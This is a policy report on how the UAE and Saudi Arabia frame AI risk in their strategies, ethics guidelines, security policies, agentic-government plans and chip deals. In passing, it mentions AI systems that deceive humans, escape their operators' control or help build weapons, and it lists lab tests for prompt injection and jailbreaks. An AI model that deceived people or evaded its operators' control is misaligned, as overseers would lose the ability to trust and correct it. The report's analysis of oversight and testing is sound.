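# How the UAE and Saudi Arabia describe and handle AI risk in strategy, diplomacy and chip deals

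## Who makes AI policy in the Gulf, and what counts as a risk

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies that have invested heavily in artificial intelligence since 2017. Both governments have published AI strategies and ethics principles, and Saudi Arabia has also published a national method for managing AI risks. Both have signed declarations at international AI summits, and companies linked to both states have bought advanced American chips under US government security conditions. Each of these texts describes some of what could go wrong with AI. A common reading holds that Gulf officials treat AI risk as a matter of ethics, cybersecurity and reputation, and leave aside larger dangers. To test that reading, we need to know who writes the documents, what force they have and what "risk" covers in each.

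### Why two oil exporters want AI

Oil and gas income built both states, and both governments have planned for years for that income to fall. AI is one of the industries they hope will make up the difference. The UAE hopes AI will add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of growth, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Saudi Aramco, took 49% of Humain, the kingdom's AI company, and is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026).

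Oil money still pays for much of the move away from oil, so a year of low oil revenue can slow that move. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain is arranging a stock-market listing and billions in new capital while Saudi Arabia curbs its own spending.

The Emirati government is writing rules for AI systems that it also plans to use itself. In April 2026 the Cabinet set a target of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*.

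### The Emirati bodies

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi holds most of the oil, and its ruler is the federal president. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is prime minister. AI work follows roughly the same split. The federal Cabinet, under the prime minister, issues strategies and charters, while companies and funds tied to Abu Dhabi buy the chips and build the data centres.

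In October 2017 Sheikh Mohammed appointed Omar Al Olama, then 27, as the world's first minister for AI. He wanted the UAE to be the "world's most prepared country" for AI, a phrase quoted in GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. Al Olama still holds the post and became head of the Prime Minister's Office in 2023, according to his UAE Cabinet biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. His AI Office was responsible for both writing and carrying out the national strategy. The OECD's policy database entry, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), still recorded no evaluation of the strategy in late 2025, eight years after its announcement.

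In June 2026 the prime minister merged the AI Office, the UAE Data Office and the digital-government arm of the telecoms regulator into an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Al Olama chairs it, and it reports directly to the Cabinet. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists the authority's duties, which include leading the AI strategy, raising the digital economy's contribution to GDP, setting standards for AI management and ensuring that federal entities comply. The same body therefore promotes AI and sets the standards for it. As announced, the compliance duty covers federal entities and does not mention private companies.

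The Cybersecurity Council, which the Cabinet set up in 2020, is a separate federal body for cyber policy and defence. It is not one of the three bodies that became part of the new authority, contrary to the headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The new authority has a supporting role in cybersecurity.

G42, a state-linked AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the main Emirati buyer of American chips. MGX, an investment company backed by G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, started in March 2024 with a mandate to develop more than $100 billion in AI assets (Ghaith, 2026, *Behind UAE's AI growth is a governance model built to safeguard ethics*). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs both G42 and MGX, so the same official oversees chip purchases and national security. The UAE also develops general-purpose AI of its own.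 The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, builds the Falcon language models and has released their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

### The Saudi bodies

Saudi Arabia has a shorter chain of authority over AI policy. King Salman created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) by royal order in August 2019, linked it directly to the prime minister and put the deputy prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, at the head of its board. The crown prince has since become prime minister and kept the chair, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President*, so he now chairs SDAIA and is also the prime minister it reports to. In August 2026, a royal decree renewed the Cabinet under him and kept every minister in place, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026).

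Amlak's *Royal Decrees* lists, in translation, the eight other members of SDAIA's first board. Four were the interior minister, the national security adviser, the head of general intelligence and the head of state security. The other four were the ministers of commerce, finance, communications and economy. There was no seat for health, justice or the Human Rights Commission, which got a new chairman in the same batch of decrees. The authority that later wrote the kingdom's AI ethics principles therefore began under officials responsible for security and growth. SDAIA is also an operator. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) describes it as the sole entity responsible for national data and includes cloud services among its tasks.

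Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority dates from 2017 and reports to the King. Its *About NCA* page lists the state's vital interests first in its remit, followed by national security and critical infrastructure. A royal decree of December 2024, cited in the authority's *Laws and Regulations*, also gives it legal powers to identify cybersecurity violations.

The crown prince also chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that launched Humain, the main Saudi buyer of American chips, in May 2025. Humain's partners include Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). PIF has held 51% of Humain since 1 November 2026, when Aramco completed its purchase of the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The crown prince therefore heads both the body that writes the AI guidance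 and the fund that controls Humain, one of the companies the guidance applies to.

### Chips, data centres and Washington

Training a leading AI model, or serving one to millions of people, takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. G42, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia back Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Humain plans three gigawatts of capacity by 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A state with that much computing power on its soil can run ministries and defence systems on machines under its own jurisdiction, rent out the rest, and use the capacity as leverage in negotiations.

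Ghaith interviewed Khaled Alnuaimi, an AI specialist from the UAE's National Experts Programme, who calls this capacity "sovereign AI" and considers it a national necessity. He argues that countries without it risk "structural dependence on external providers".

Most of the chips are American designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which foreign buyers need an export licence and what conditions come with it. Its main worry in the Gulf has been that China might get the chips or access to them. Sovereign computing in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh has therefore depended on US permission. Some of it also serves foreign customers. Of the 84 megawatts that Humain added to its Nvidia plans in October 2026, 50 are for an unnamed American client, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW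 AI computing plan* (2026).

### Timeline, 2017 to December 2026

- 2017: Saudi Arabia founds its National Cybersecurity Authority. In October the UAE appoints an AI minister and announces its AI strategy; a first strategy text follows in about 2018.
- August 2019: King Salman creates SDAIA.
- October 2020: The kingdom's first AI strategy comes out, SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020).
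- October 2023: BIS extends its licensing rules for advanced chips to both states.
- November 2023: Both sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- 2024: The UAE issues an AI charter in June and approves an international AI policy in October.
- May 2025: PIF launches Humain, and G42 and its American partners announce Stargate UAE.
- November 2025: The US Commerce Department approves large chip sales to G42 and Humain.
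- February 2026: Saudi Arabia announces at a summit in New Delhi that it has joined the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, as InDiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom's rise in global AI governance bodies* reports. At the end of the month the United States and Israel go to war with Iran.
- June 2026: The UAE creates its Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority.
- July 2026: Washington eases its chip-export rules for the UAE.
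- September 2026: Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, reports on the kingdom's new method for managing AI risks.
- November 2026: Aramco completes its purchase of 49% of Humain. Abu Dhabi signs agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, the subject of The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

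### Four questions to put to any document

Risk framing is the choice of which harms a document presents as risks and how it describes who suffers them, who or what causes them, who must act and what they must do.

A hypothetical government circular might say: "Each ministry shall review its chatbot once a year, so that inaccurate answers do not weaken public confidence in digital services." The harm here is a loss of confidence in the government's services, which the government suffers. There is no mention of a resident who misses a visa deadline because of a wrong answer. The cause is inaccurate software, not an attack or the decision to use a chatbot for visa questions. The action is a yearly review by the ministry that runs the chatbot, with no outside check and no level of error at which the ministry must switch it off.

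The sentence could instead read, "A ministry shall reverse any penalty on a resident who relied on its chatbot's wrong answer." The chatbot and the mistake are the same, but now the resident is the injured party and the ministry owes a remedy. Either sentence could appear under "accuracy" or "trust" in a list of principles, so counting headings is a poor way to judge what a government fears.

### Five kinds of risk

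Answers to the first two questions fall into five groups. The chatbot can illustrate all of them.

| Kind of risk | Who or what suffers | With a government chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical harm to individuals | A person, through bias, loss of privacy or unfair treatment | It gives worse advice to people who write in Urdu |
| Cybersecurity | Systems and data, through attack or intrusion | An attacker extracts residents' records |
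| Reputational and economic loss | An organisation's standing or income, or the wider economy | Mocking screenshots spread and the ministry scraps the project |
| National security | The state's defence, secrets or independence | A foreign service uses it to map the staff of a defence ministry |
| Catastrophic risk | Whole populations, through mass death or lasting loss of human control | The model behind it gives a user working help with a biological weapon |

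The groups overlap, partly because cybersecurity is named for a cause of harm and the others for what is harmed. Stealing a model's weights is a cyber intrusion, but the main harm may be to national security, or worse if the model is dangerous enough. Statements also mix the groups. In Ghaith's article, Alnuaimi's worry about deepfakes covers misinformation, manipulated public opinion, damaged reputations and lost trust in digital media, which fall under at least two of the five rows and possibly three. The workable rule is to classify a statement by the harms its writers name, leaving out any others a reader could imagine following from them.

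Risk managers often use "catastrophic" for the highest severity rating on a scoring grid, where it can mean a big financial loss or a long outage. Both are far less severe than what the word means in the table.

### Binding law and guidance

The effect of a policy document depends a good deal on whether anyone can enforce it. A binding law creates duties, and a court or regulator can penalise those who break them. Guidance is official advice, and ignoring it carries no legal penalty in itself, though a ministry may treat it as an order and a contractor who ignores it may lose business.

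Most Gulf writing on AI is guidance. Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law and has announced no process for making one, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a survey by the law firm CMS. A draft "Global AI Hub Law" of April 2025 dealt with foreign data hosted on Saudi soil and did not regulate AI systems. CMS classes SDAIA's guidelines and frameworks as non-binding unless they connect to an enforceable law, such as the one on personal data. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, points out that the AI ethics principles describe SDAIA as their "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority". The two accounts are compatible, but on CMS's reading SDAIA can enforce the principles only where a law backs them. It could pursue a company under the data law if its chatbot mishandled personal data, but would struggle to punish a company just because its chatbot was opaque.

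Alnuaimi describes the UAE's 2024 charter as non-binding. The country's 2021 data protection law is binding on paper, but Morgan Lewis notes that as of June 2026 the government had still not issued the regulations needed to implement it, and no regulator had clear authority over private companies. Two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own data laws and commissioners who impose sanctions. Morgan Lewis reports that businesses expect the new authority to fix this on the mainland, but says the authority may prioritize AI and digital government at first.

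The US government sets the conditions on American export licences, but G42 and Humain had reason to follow them because they needed the chips and BIS could refuse the next shipment. Until Washington eased the rules for the UAE in July 2026, a chip buyer in Abu Dhabi had a more immediate reason to obey a US licence condition than a principle in the UAE's own charter. Humain, in Riyadh, is in much the same position today.

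## Risk in the UAE's 2031 strategy and later policies

Omar Al Olama's AI Office wrote the first Emirati document to deal with AI at length, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. It is undated, but its contents place it in late 2018. It describes that year's AI summer camp in the past tense, announces courses for officials from the fourth quarter, and mentions ongoing preparations for the 2019 World Government Summit. MEED's *UAE approves international AI policy* also says it was published in 2018. The Cabinet adopted the strategy on 21 April 2019, according to the Government of Dubai's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019).

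The text therefore predates ChatGPT by about four years. The AI it describes reads chest X-rays, adjusts transport timetables and answers tourists' questions. It doesn't mention general-purpose models, but that is weak evidence that the government chose to leave them out. Policies from 2022 onward are a better test of what it chose to omit.

### The eight objectives

For each of the strategy's eight objectives, the table gives the trouble that the drafters describe and what they propose to do about it.

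| Objective | The trouble | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build a reputation as an AI destination | Talent and investment go to rival cities | A national brand and a seal of approval |
| 2. Use AI in priority sectors | Cybercrime grows along with internet use | Pilots of new cybersecurity methods |
| 3. Develop a home AI industry | New products can carry too much risk for any one investor | State funding, advice and coordination |
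| 4. Adopt AI in government services | Very little; the drafters expect fewer errors | More government trials |
| 5. Train people for future jobs | Automation removes existing jobs | Courses and career advice |
| 6. Bring in leading researchers | AI experts are scarce | Visiting scholars and a virtual institute |
| 7. Provide data and infrastructure | Data sharing raises privacy concerns | A single secure data system |
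| 8. Ensure good governance and regulation | Rules lag behind AI, and cyberwarfare grows | A governance review and an international panel |

Objectives 1, 3 and 6 address the risk of too little AI, in which talent goes to Boston or Shenzhen, investors hold back, and researchers stay abroad. Much of the drafters' worry was about being left behind, and a reader who looked only for harms that AI might cause would miss this.

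The plan for a safety certificate belongs to Objective 1, on reputation. The AI Office proposed a brand called "UAI", with a seal of approval for "safe, efficient, verified AI technology". The seal would have four levels, for the public sector, the private sector, institutions and products. The strategy promised the highest worldwide standards but named none, and it did not define "safe". It was clearer about the brand's purpose, which was to attract talent and business from abroad to test and develop AI in the UAE. A seal with that purpose can still keep bad products out, because it would lose its appeal if dangerous products carried it. But the drafters were concerned with losing standing, so the common reading of Gulf documents is right for this objective.

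It is wrong about Objective 5, which gives the strategy's most precise account of harm. The drafters wrote that machines could take over around 43% of existing work activities in key sectors. Using a 2018 study by the consultancy McKinsey, they estimated that automation may affect almost 300,000 jobs in administration, support services and government. UAE nationals held about 125,000 of those jobs. Around 70% of employed Emiratis worked in the public sector. In a 2016 survey, 54% of Emirati workers named administration as their ideal future role, which the drafters warned "may not exist in the future".

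Here workers are harmed when employers, of which the state is one of the largest, decide to automate. This harm is economic and does not fit well under ethics, cybersecurity or reputation. The strategy counts nationals' jobs separately. Subtracting them from the total leaves up to 175,000 jobs held by foreigners, a group the strategy does not discuss. It cautions that its estimates of what machines could do come from American job descriptions, and that Emirati working practices often differ. It proposes training for the public, about 2,000 science and engineering graduates a year, and every senior official, along with career advice for workers at risk.

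The promised growth depends on the same automation that would displace clerks. The AI Office estimated 335 billion dirhams in extra output, an increase of 26%, by assuming that automation "happens to the full extent it can in each industry". If the government slowed automation to protect clerks' jobs, the gain would be smaller. The drafters put a value in dirhams on the extra output but not on the lost jobs, so readers cannot calculate a net figure from the strategy.

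Privacy, under Objective 7, gets much less attention. The strategy calls data the oil of the future and wants the government to release more of it. At the time, the UAE had published 537 datasets, compared with more than 10,000 in Canada. The strategy treats privacy as a set of "concerns" for secure infrastructure to manage and does not describe what happens to a person whose records leak. It mentions an Australian system in which researchers need an ethics committee's approval to work with health records, and it notes the new rights that European consumers had just gained. It leaves the Emirati rules for a consultative group to consider later.

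### "Global risks from AI"

The 2031 strategy discusses larger dangers only under Objective 8. It says that innovation in AI can "create risks to society", that dependence on software leaves an economy more open to disruption, and that cyberwarfare capability will keep growing. It calls for a coherent national approach to cybersecurity, arguing that ad hoc efforts are inefficient and leave gaps. The passage focuses on harm to the economy and does not identify an attacker.

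The UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, a committee of officials from the federal government and all seven emirates, was responsible for closing the gaps. It would review the country's approach to data management, ethics and cybersecurity, as well as "the latest international best practices in legislation and global risks from AI". This could mean that the Council would study global risks from AI, or only how other countries handle them. Either way, the phrase does not specify which risks, so it could include catastrophic risk but cannot be counted as a reference to it.

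The same Council was also responsible for finding uses for AI in government and overseeing the whole strategy, so its members would review the risks of a programme whose success they were accountable for.

The last item under Objective 8 was an intergovernmental panel on AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France had called in March 2018 for an "IPCC for Artificial Intelligence", named after the UN body that assesses climate science. The AI Office wrote that the UAE wanted to help France and others set it up. The panel would help governments and companies understand how AI affects societies, and would give future regulation a more "enforceable" basis.

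The strategy also said that the UAE's practical experience would be an asset in AI policy discussions, because such discussions can easily fall into "abstract or implausible science fiction". It gave no example of this. Soon afterwards, it raised the question of whether AI could take over important human decisions such as going to war, and answered that today's actions "are still very much under human control". Read in context, the science fiction remark expresses a preference for trials over speculation and does not deny that AI could be dangerous.

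The preference has a drawback, though, because most of the argument about catastrophic risk concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A trial can show that a diagnostic tool misses tuberculosis in some patients, but it can show much less about systems that don't exist.

### The ethics guidelines of 2022

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Office published a longer and more practical text, the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022). Its eight principles say that AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent, explainable, secure, human-centred, environmentally sustainable and respectful of privacy. The guidelines are non-binding, and the AI Office accepts no responsibility for their misuse.

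They apply only to AI systems that make or inform "significant decisions". A decision can be significant because it greatly affects one person, as when a company makes an employee redundant, or because it belongs to a large set of decisions whose effects add up. For example, a popular website's choice of what to show a visitor hardly affects that visitor, but a bias in those choices reaches many people. The examples given of areas where such sets of decisions can affect society include the structure of government, the division of power between large groups, and conflict and war. "Critical" decisions are the individual ones with the highest stakes, such as a verdict that could bring a life sentence.

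The Emirati guidelines cover war and the division of power, a wider scope than most people would expect of an ethics code. But they depend on there being a significant decision, because they focus on what an organisation uses a model for, while rules for the most capable models usually start from what a model can do. A company that has trained a powerful model but not yet used it has made no decisions about anyone, so it would have little to do under the guidelines. It is also hard to identify a significant decision when a general-purpose chatbot explains to a user how to grow a dangerous pathogen.

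Most of the harms in the guidelines are small in scale and concrete:

- A government service matches names badly and sends parents large bills for child maintenance that they do not owe.
- A border camera takes the tic of a traveller with Tourette syndrome for suspicious behaviour.
- A recruitment tool learns to reject applicants by name and nationality, because it learned from the records of a company whose staff mostly shared one ethnic background.

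In each case a person is harmed by poor data or a careless organisation. Responsibility falls on the organisations that build and operate AI, which should test for bias, tell people when AI has made a significant decision about them, and let them challenge it. For critical decisions they should also bring in outside auditors. Much of this is worded as something organisations "should consider", and no regulator has the job of checking compliance.

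Some later passages do not fit the common reading, though the earlier ones fit it well. Under the principle on robustness and safety, AI systems should not be able to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans". Nations should cooperate to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and there should be active cooperation against "corner-cutting on safety standards". AI systems should stay secure and controllable for as long as they run, and designated people should be able to override those that significantly affect lives. Under the principle on human-centred AI, no one should delegate decisions on lethal force to a machine, and humanity "should retain the power to govern itself".

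These statements about control, deception and war show that officials thought of AI risk as more than bias and data leaks. But two of them are weaker than they first appear. The rule on control applies only "to the extent permitted by technology", so a developer who does not know how to control a system could satisfy it by pointing out that no one else knows either, even though control matters most in that case. The sentence on shutting down harmful AI "in the most extreme cases" comes from guidance on software that nudges people's emotions, next to advice on training parents, nurses and social workers to notice such influence. It is therefore weaker evidence of concern about runaway systems than it would be on its own.

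The document covers some misuse. Under its guidance, operators should assess whether someone could use a system maliciously, set thresholds for acceptable results and have a tested fallback plan. Its example is DeepLocker, malware that IBM researchers built to show how AI could help an attack stay hidden until it recognises its target's face or voice. This is a cybersecurity case, and the thresholds concern system performance. The document sets no level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop.

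The guidelines contain no plans for AI more capable than the systems of 2022. They do not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Apart from a promise of future reviews, they include nothing on how the rules should change as models improve. The passages on control and deception would matter most for more capable systems, but they are general statements that neither set a test nor make anyone responsible for applying one.

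### The charter and the foreign-policy position of 2024

The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is much shorter than the previous text, with twelve principles, most of them one or two sentences long. Its cover is dated July 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* puts its adoption on 30 July, later than the June date in some accounts. The charter applies to every sector that develops or uses AI, without the earlier text's limit to significant decisions. But the AI Office left out nearly all the detail, including the passages on weapons, deception and the power to override a system, as well as the appeals and audits.

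Under its safety principle, AI systems should meet the highest safety standards, and the country "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". Removal is a serious measure that Emirati policies rarely mention. But of the four questions about harm, victim, cause and duty, the drafters answered only the last, and at best partly. They did not say which risks would justify removal, who would be in danger, or who should remove the system. A company could read the principle as an invitation to fix its own product when it sees fit.

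Another principle, "Peaceful Coexistence with AI", says only that technology should improve the well-being of communities "without compromising human security or fundamental rights". The title suggests that humans and machines might one day be in conflict, but "human security" could cover anything from crime to extinction. The charter's principle on human oversight has a clearer aim, correcting errors and biases, which is an ordinary concern of an ethics code.

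Two months later, the UAE Government issued the *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), a text for foreign audiences. Cabral (2024) reported in *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology* that the Cabinet approved it that October. It sets out six principles whose initials spell ACCESS: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety.

The paragraph on safety is mostly about security. It opens with the UAE's commitment to "enhancing artificial intelligence security" and supports this by citing the creation of the Cybersecurity Council and the country's membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose member states support the G7's principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The government's own summary of the document, *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, renders the opening phrase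 as "enhancing the safety of AI use". In the newspaper report, Cabral lists the sixth principle as "security". Officials and reporters seem to have treated the two words as interchangeable in English. In writing on advanced AI, security usually means protecting a system from people, while safety means preventing it from harming them, even when it works exactly as its owner intended.

The UAE's Hiroshima membership is modest evidence against the common reading, because the G7 code covers advanced models and their dangers. But the UAE included those dangers only by reference, without naming them. It had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety ten months earlier, but the document's survey of the country's international work omits it.

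The foreign-policy section contains a stronger exception. In the fourth of its five points, the UAE supports international rules that would hold states accountable for building AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". This point is unusual for an Emirati AI text because it covers all four questions. States suffer the harm, other states cause it by building hostile AI, and the international community must respond by making and applying rules. Of the five groups of risk, this one belongs to national security, which the common reading leaves out entirely.

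The fourth point covers only harm that a nation intends, so the proposed rule would not apply if a developer lost control of a system and it then did great damage. The document also treats the rule as one for other countries. It lists defence among the fields in which G42 and other Emirati companies apply AI, but does not suggest that the rule might one day concern them. It presents the free release of the Falcon language model as a gift to the world's AI community, but does not discuss whether a hostile state could use such a model for the harm the fourth point condemns.

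Another risk appears in the introduction, which condemns fanatical ideology, hate speech, racism and sectarianism as obstacles to progress. It cites the UAE's leading role in UN Security Council meetings about AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation. The concern is that what people say with AI's help could harm public order and social peace, which is partly an ethical issue and partly one of national security.

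The official summary page gives the document's objectives, its six principles and its expected outcomes, such as economic diversification and a stronger global position for the UAE. It leaves out the five foreign-policy points, including the rule against AI built to destabilise nations.

### The cybersecurity policy for AI

The 2024 texts contain few instructions that an engineer could follow, but the UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* contains many. It sets minimum security requirements for organisations that adopt AI in the UAE. The government's page on the policy is dated 2 July 2026.

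The requirements fall into six domains. Organisations must keep an inventory of their AI systems and install security patches on time. They must control who can access training data, and protect models from the design stage onwards. They must prepare for adversarial attacks, in which someone feeds a system inputs that make it misbehave, and they must monitor for intrusions, report them and preserve evidence. In these requirements, the cause of harm is nearly always an attacker or a vulnerability, and the harm is to a system or its data.

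One domain, "Operational Safety", requires human oversight of critical decisions, testing, and plans to keep systems running. These requirements address reliability, such as preventing a hospital's AI from failing during a shift. The requirements listed in the official summary do not cover misuse, so a reliable model that helped a user plan a massacre could still meet all of them.

The policy could still help reduce larger dangers that it doesn't mention. A developer who protects its models as the Council requires also makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights of a dangerous one. Classified by the harms its writers name, this is only a cybersecurity policy. But it may do more to prevent a catastrophe than the ethics guidelines' sentence about humanity governing itself, because an organisation can tell whether it has complied with the policy.

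### What became of the seal, the review and the panel

In the ethics guidelines of December 2022, four years after the strategy, the AI Office still described its UAI seal as "under development". Under Objective 8, the office's record of achievements on the UAE Government's *UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* page lists the Council's contributions to laws on personal data, cybercrime and electronic signatures, and its guides to deepfakes, AI and blockchain. It does not list a seal, a review of global risks or a panel.

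Two other marks have since taken up parts of the seal's purpose. The first, the Dubai AI Seal, belongs to Dubai alone. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* page describes it as a free certificate for companies, meant to speed up the growth of Dubai's AI industry. The centre checks that an applicant supplies AI, then places it in one of six tiers, from E up to S, by its contribution to Dubai's economy. Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI* reports that 325 companies had applied by May 2025. That October, the emirate's finance department urged government bodies to give AI contracts only to holders of the Dubai seal, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance calls on government entities to contract AI certified suppliers*. Neither the centre's check nor the tier measures whether a supplier's products are safe.

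The second is closer to the idea of 2018. In 2026 the Cyber Security Council, the American network company Cisco and a firm called Open Innovation AI launched a National AI Test and Validation Lab in Abu Dhabi, which will give systems that pass its tests a national certification mark. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* lists what the lab examines:

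- whether a model holds up under unusual conditions;
- whether it leaks private data;
- whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack it (prompt injection);
- whether a user can talk it out of its own rules (a jailbreak);
- whether the components it depends on are trustworthy;
- how autonomous agents behave.

The first strategy promised "verified" AI, and this lab would carry out actual verification. The lab's published list of tests does not include one for whether a model can help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control. The jailbreak and agent tests could touch on both, depending on what the testers ask the systems to do. Because the Cyber Security Council runs the scheme, certification has moved from a reputation programme to a security one.

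The review of global risks left little record. At the Council's seventh meeting, in October 2019, its cybersecurity group recommended ways to overcome "challenges that may arise in the future because of AI adoption", according to RAK EGA's *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council meeting* (2019), a notice from the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah. These recommendations may have been part of the review. If so, the review was given to cybersecurity specialists, who addressed the challenges of adopting AI in the UAE instead of global risks. The UAE Government's *Artificial intelligence in government policies* currently describes the Council's task as proposing policies for an "AI-friendly ecosystem", encouraging research and speeding up adoption, and does not mention a review of risks. The government restructured the Council in 2024, and when it met in October 2025 its committees presented energy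 data platforms, patents and industrial projects, according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain advances national AI initiatives*.

The UN General Assembly, rather than the UAE and France, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Minkara's account for the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel's 40 members will publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. One of them is Tuka Alhanai, a computer engineer at New York University Abu Dhabi. In *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed her appointment as a sign of Emirati scientific talent and promised to support the panel's first report.

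Her seat gives the UAE no vote on the panel, because members serve in their personal capacity, as Guterres made clear in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The UAE can claim some part in the panel's origins. A high-level advisory group to the UN Secretary-General recommended it, and the 2024 position paper counts membership of that group among the country's contributions. The panel is weaker than the 2018 plan in one way, since it assesses evidence and has no role in making regulation enforceable. Of the three promises, the 2018 plan is the only one whose successor has an explicit duty to study AI's risks for the whole world.

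### AI agents in government

In 2026 the Emirati government produced more policy on AI agents than on any other use of AI, and most of it aimed to expand their use. In April the Cabinet set a target of moving half of the federal government's work to agents, which would analyse data, recommend actions and run workflows "without human intervention", according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI to take over half of UAE public sector*. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed the plan as an "AI hazard", meaning any development that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The label is fair, but it would fit almost any large government's plans for AI.

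In May, after the target was set, the Cabinet approved a governance framework that sets out the responsibilities of every ministry and federal body in the project, and it launched a programme to train 80,000 government employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Public-sector clerks now face the automation predicted in the 2018 strategy, and the government's remedy is still training. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* reports that by August the project had a principle, "human leads, AI enables", and a scheme for classifying tasks. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) also describes an approach centred on human oversight and the responsibility of officials. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), a practical guide for ministries, adds that services with agents should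 protect users' privacy and provide human support when a user needs it.

These rules change one of the four answers, the one about who must act. That answer is now firm inside the federal government, because ministries work under the Cabinet and cannot treat its framework as casually as a private company can treat the charter. The answers about harm have hardly changed. The people at risk are users of public services, who might lose privacy, get a wrong result or have no human being to talk to.

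Tax auditing is one of the first four jobs that the government gave to agents. If an agent examines a shop owner's accounts and proposes a penalty, that is a significant decision under the 2022 ethics guidelines because it has legal effects on a person. The tax authority should then tell the owner that AI played a part, offer a way to contest the result, and consider having a human reviewer settle the dispute. None of this applies if the agent only sorts files by date. The new classification of tasks could turn that distinction into a working rule and reconcile "human leads" in August with "without human intervention" in April, depending on which tasks officials place in each class.

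*UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the Cabinet approved the government's first full strategy for AI agents and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies build and run agents inside secure government infrastructure. A single platform makes the agents easier to monitor and switch off, but a flaw in it could affect many ministries at once. Under Objective 8, the 2031 strategy, drafted in 2018, warned of this vulnerability in interconnected systems.

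*Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that in September the prime minister launched an AI adviser to make the Cabinet's decisions faster and more accurate. The 2022 guidelines give the structure of government, the law and international relations as examples of matters with a large effect on society, and all three could come before the Cabinet. By the guidelines' definitions, a system that advises on such matters informs significant decisions and should do so impartially, with humans making the final choice. But the guidelines are voluntary, and the Cabinet would have to apply them to itself. The UAE and the World Economic Forum have since begun drafting global principles for using AI in government planning and decisions, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE and WEF to draw up global rules for AI*.

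## Risk in the Saudi data and AI strategy and SDAIA's ethics principles

Saudi Arabia's first AI strategy came out in October 2020, about two years after the Emirati one, and covers risk even less. In 32 pages, SDAIA listed the dangers of AI once, in a parenthesis: "some challenges are emerging (data protection, automation, cybersecurity)". The same sentence mentions "a tremendous amount of opportunities", with disaster management, road safety and energy use as examples.

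### What the strategy does with its three challenges

Data protection gets the most attention of the three. SDAIA wanted government bodies to publish all their data by default, unless this would compromise security, data protection or privacy. That exception is the strategy's clearest example of a risk limiting what the government wants to do. SDAIA argued that privacy standards would benefit society and give investors the stable rules they need.

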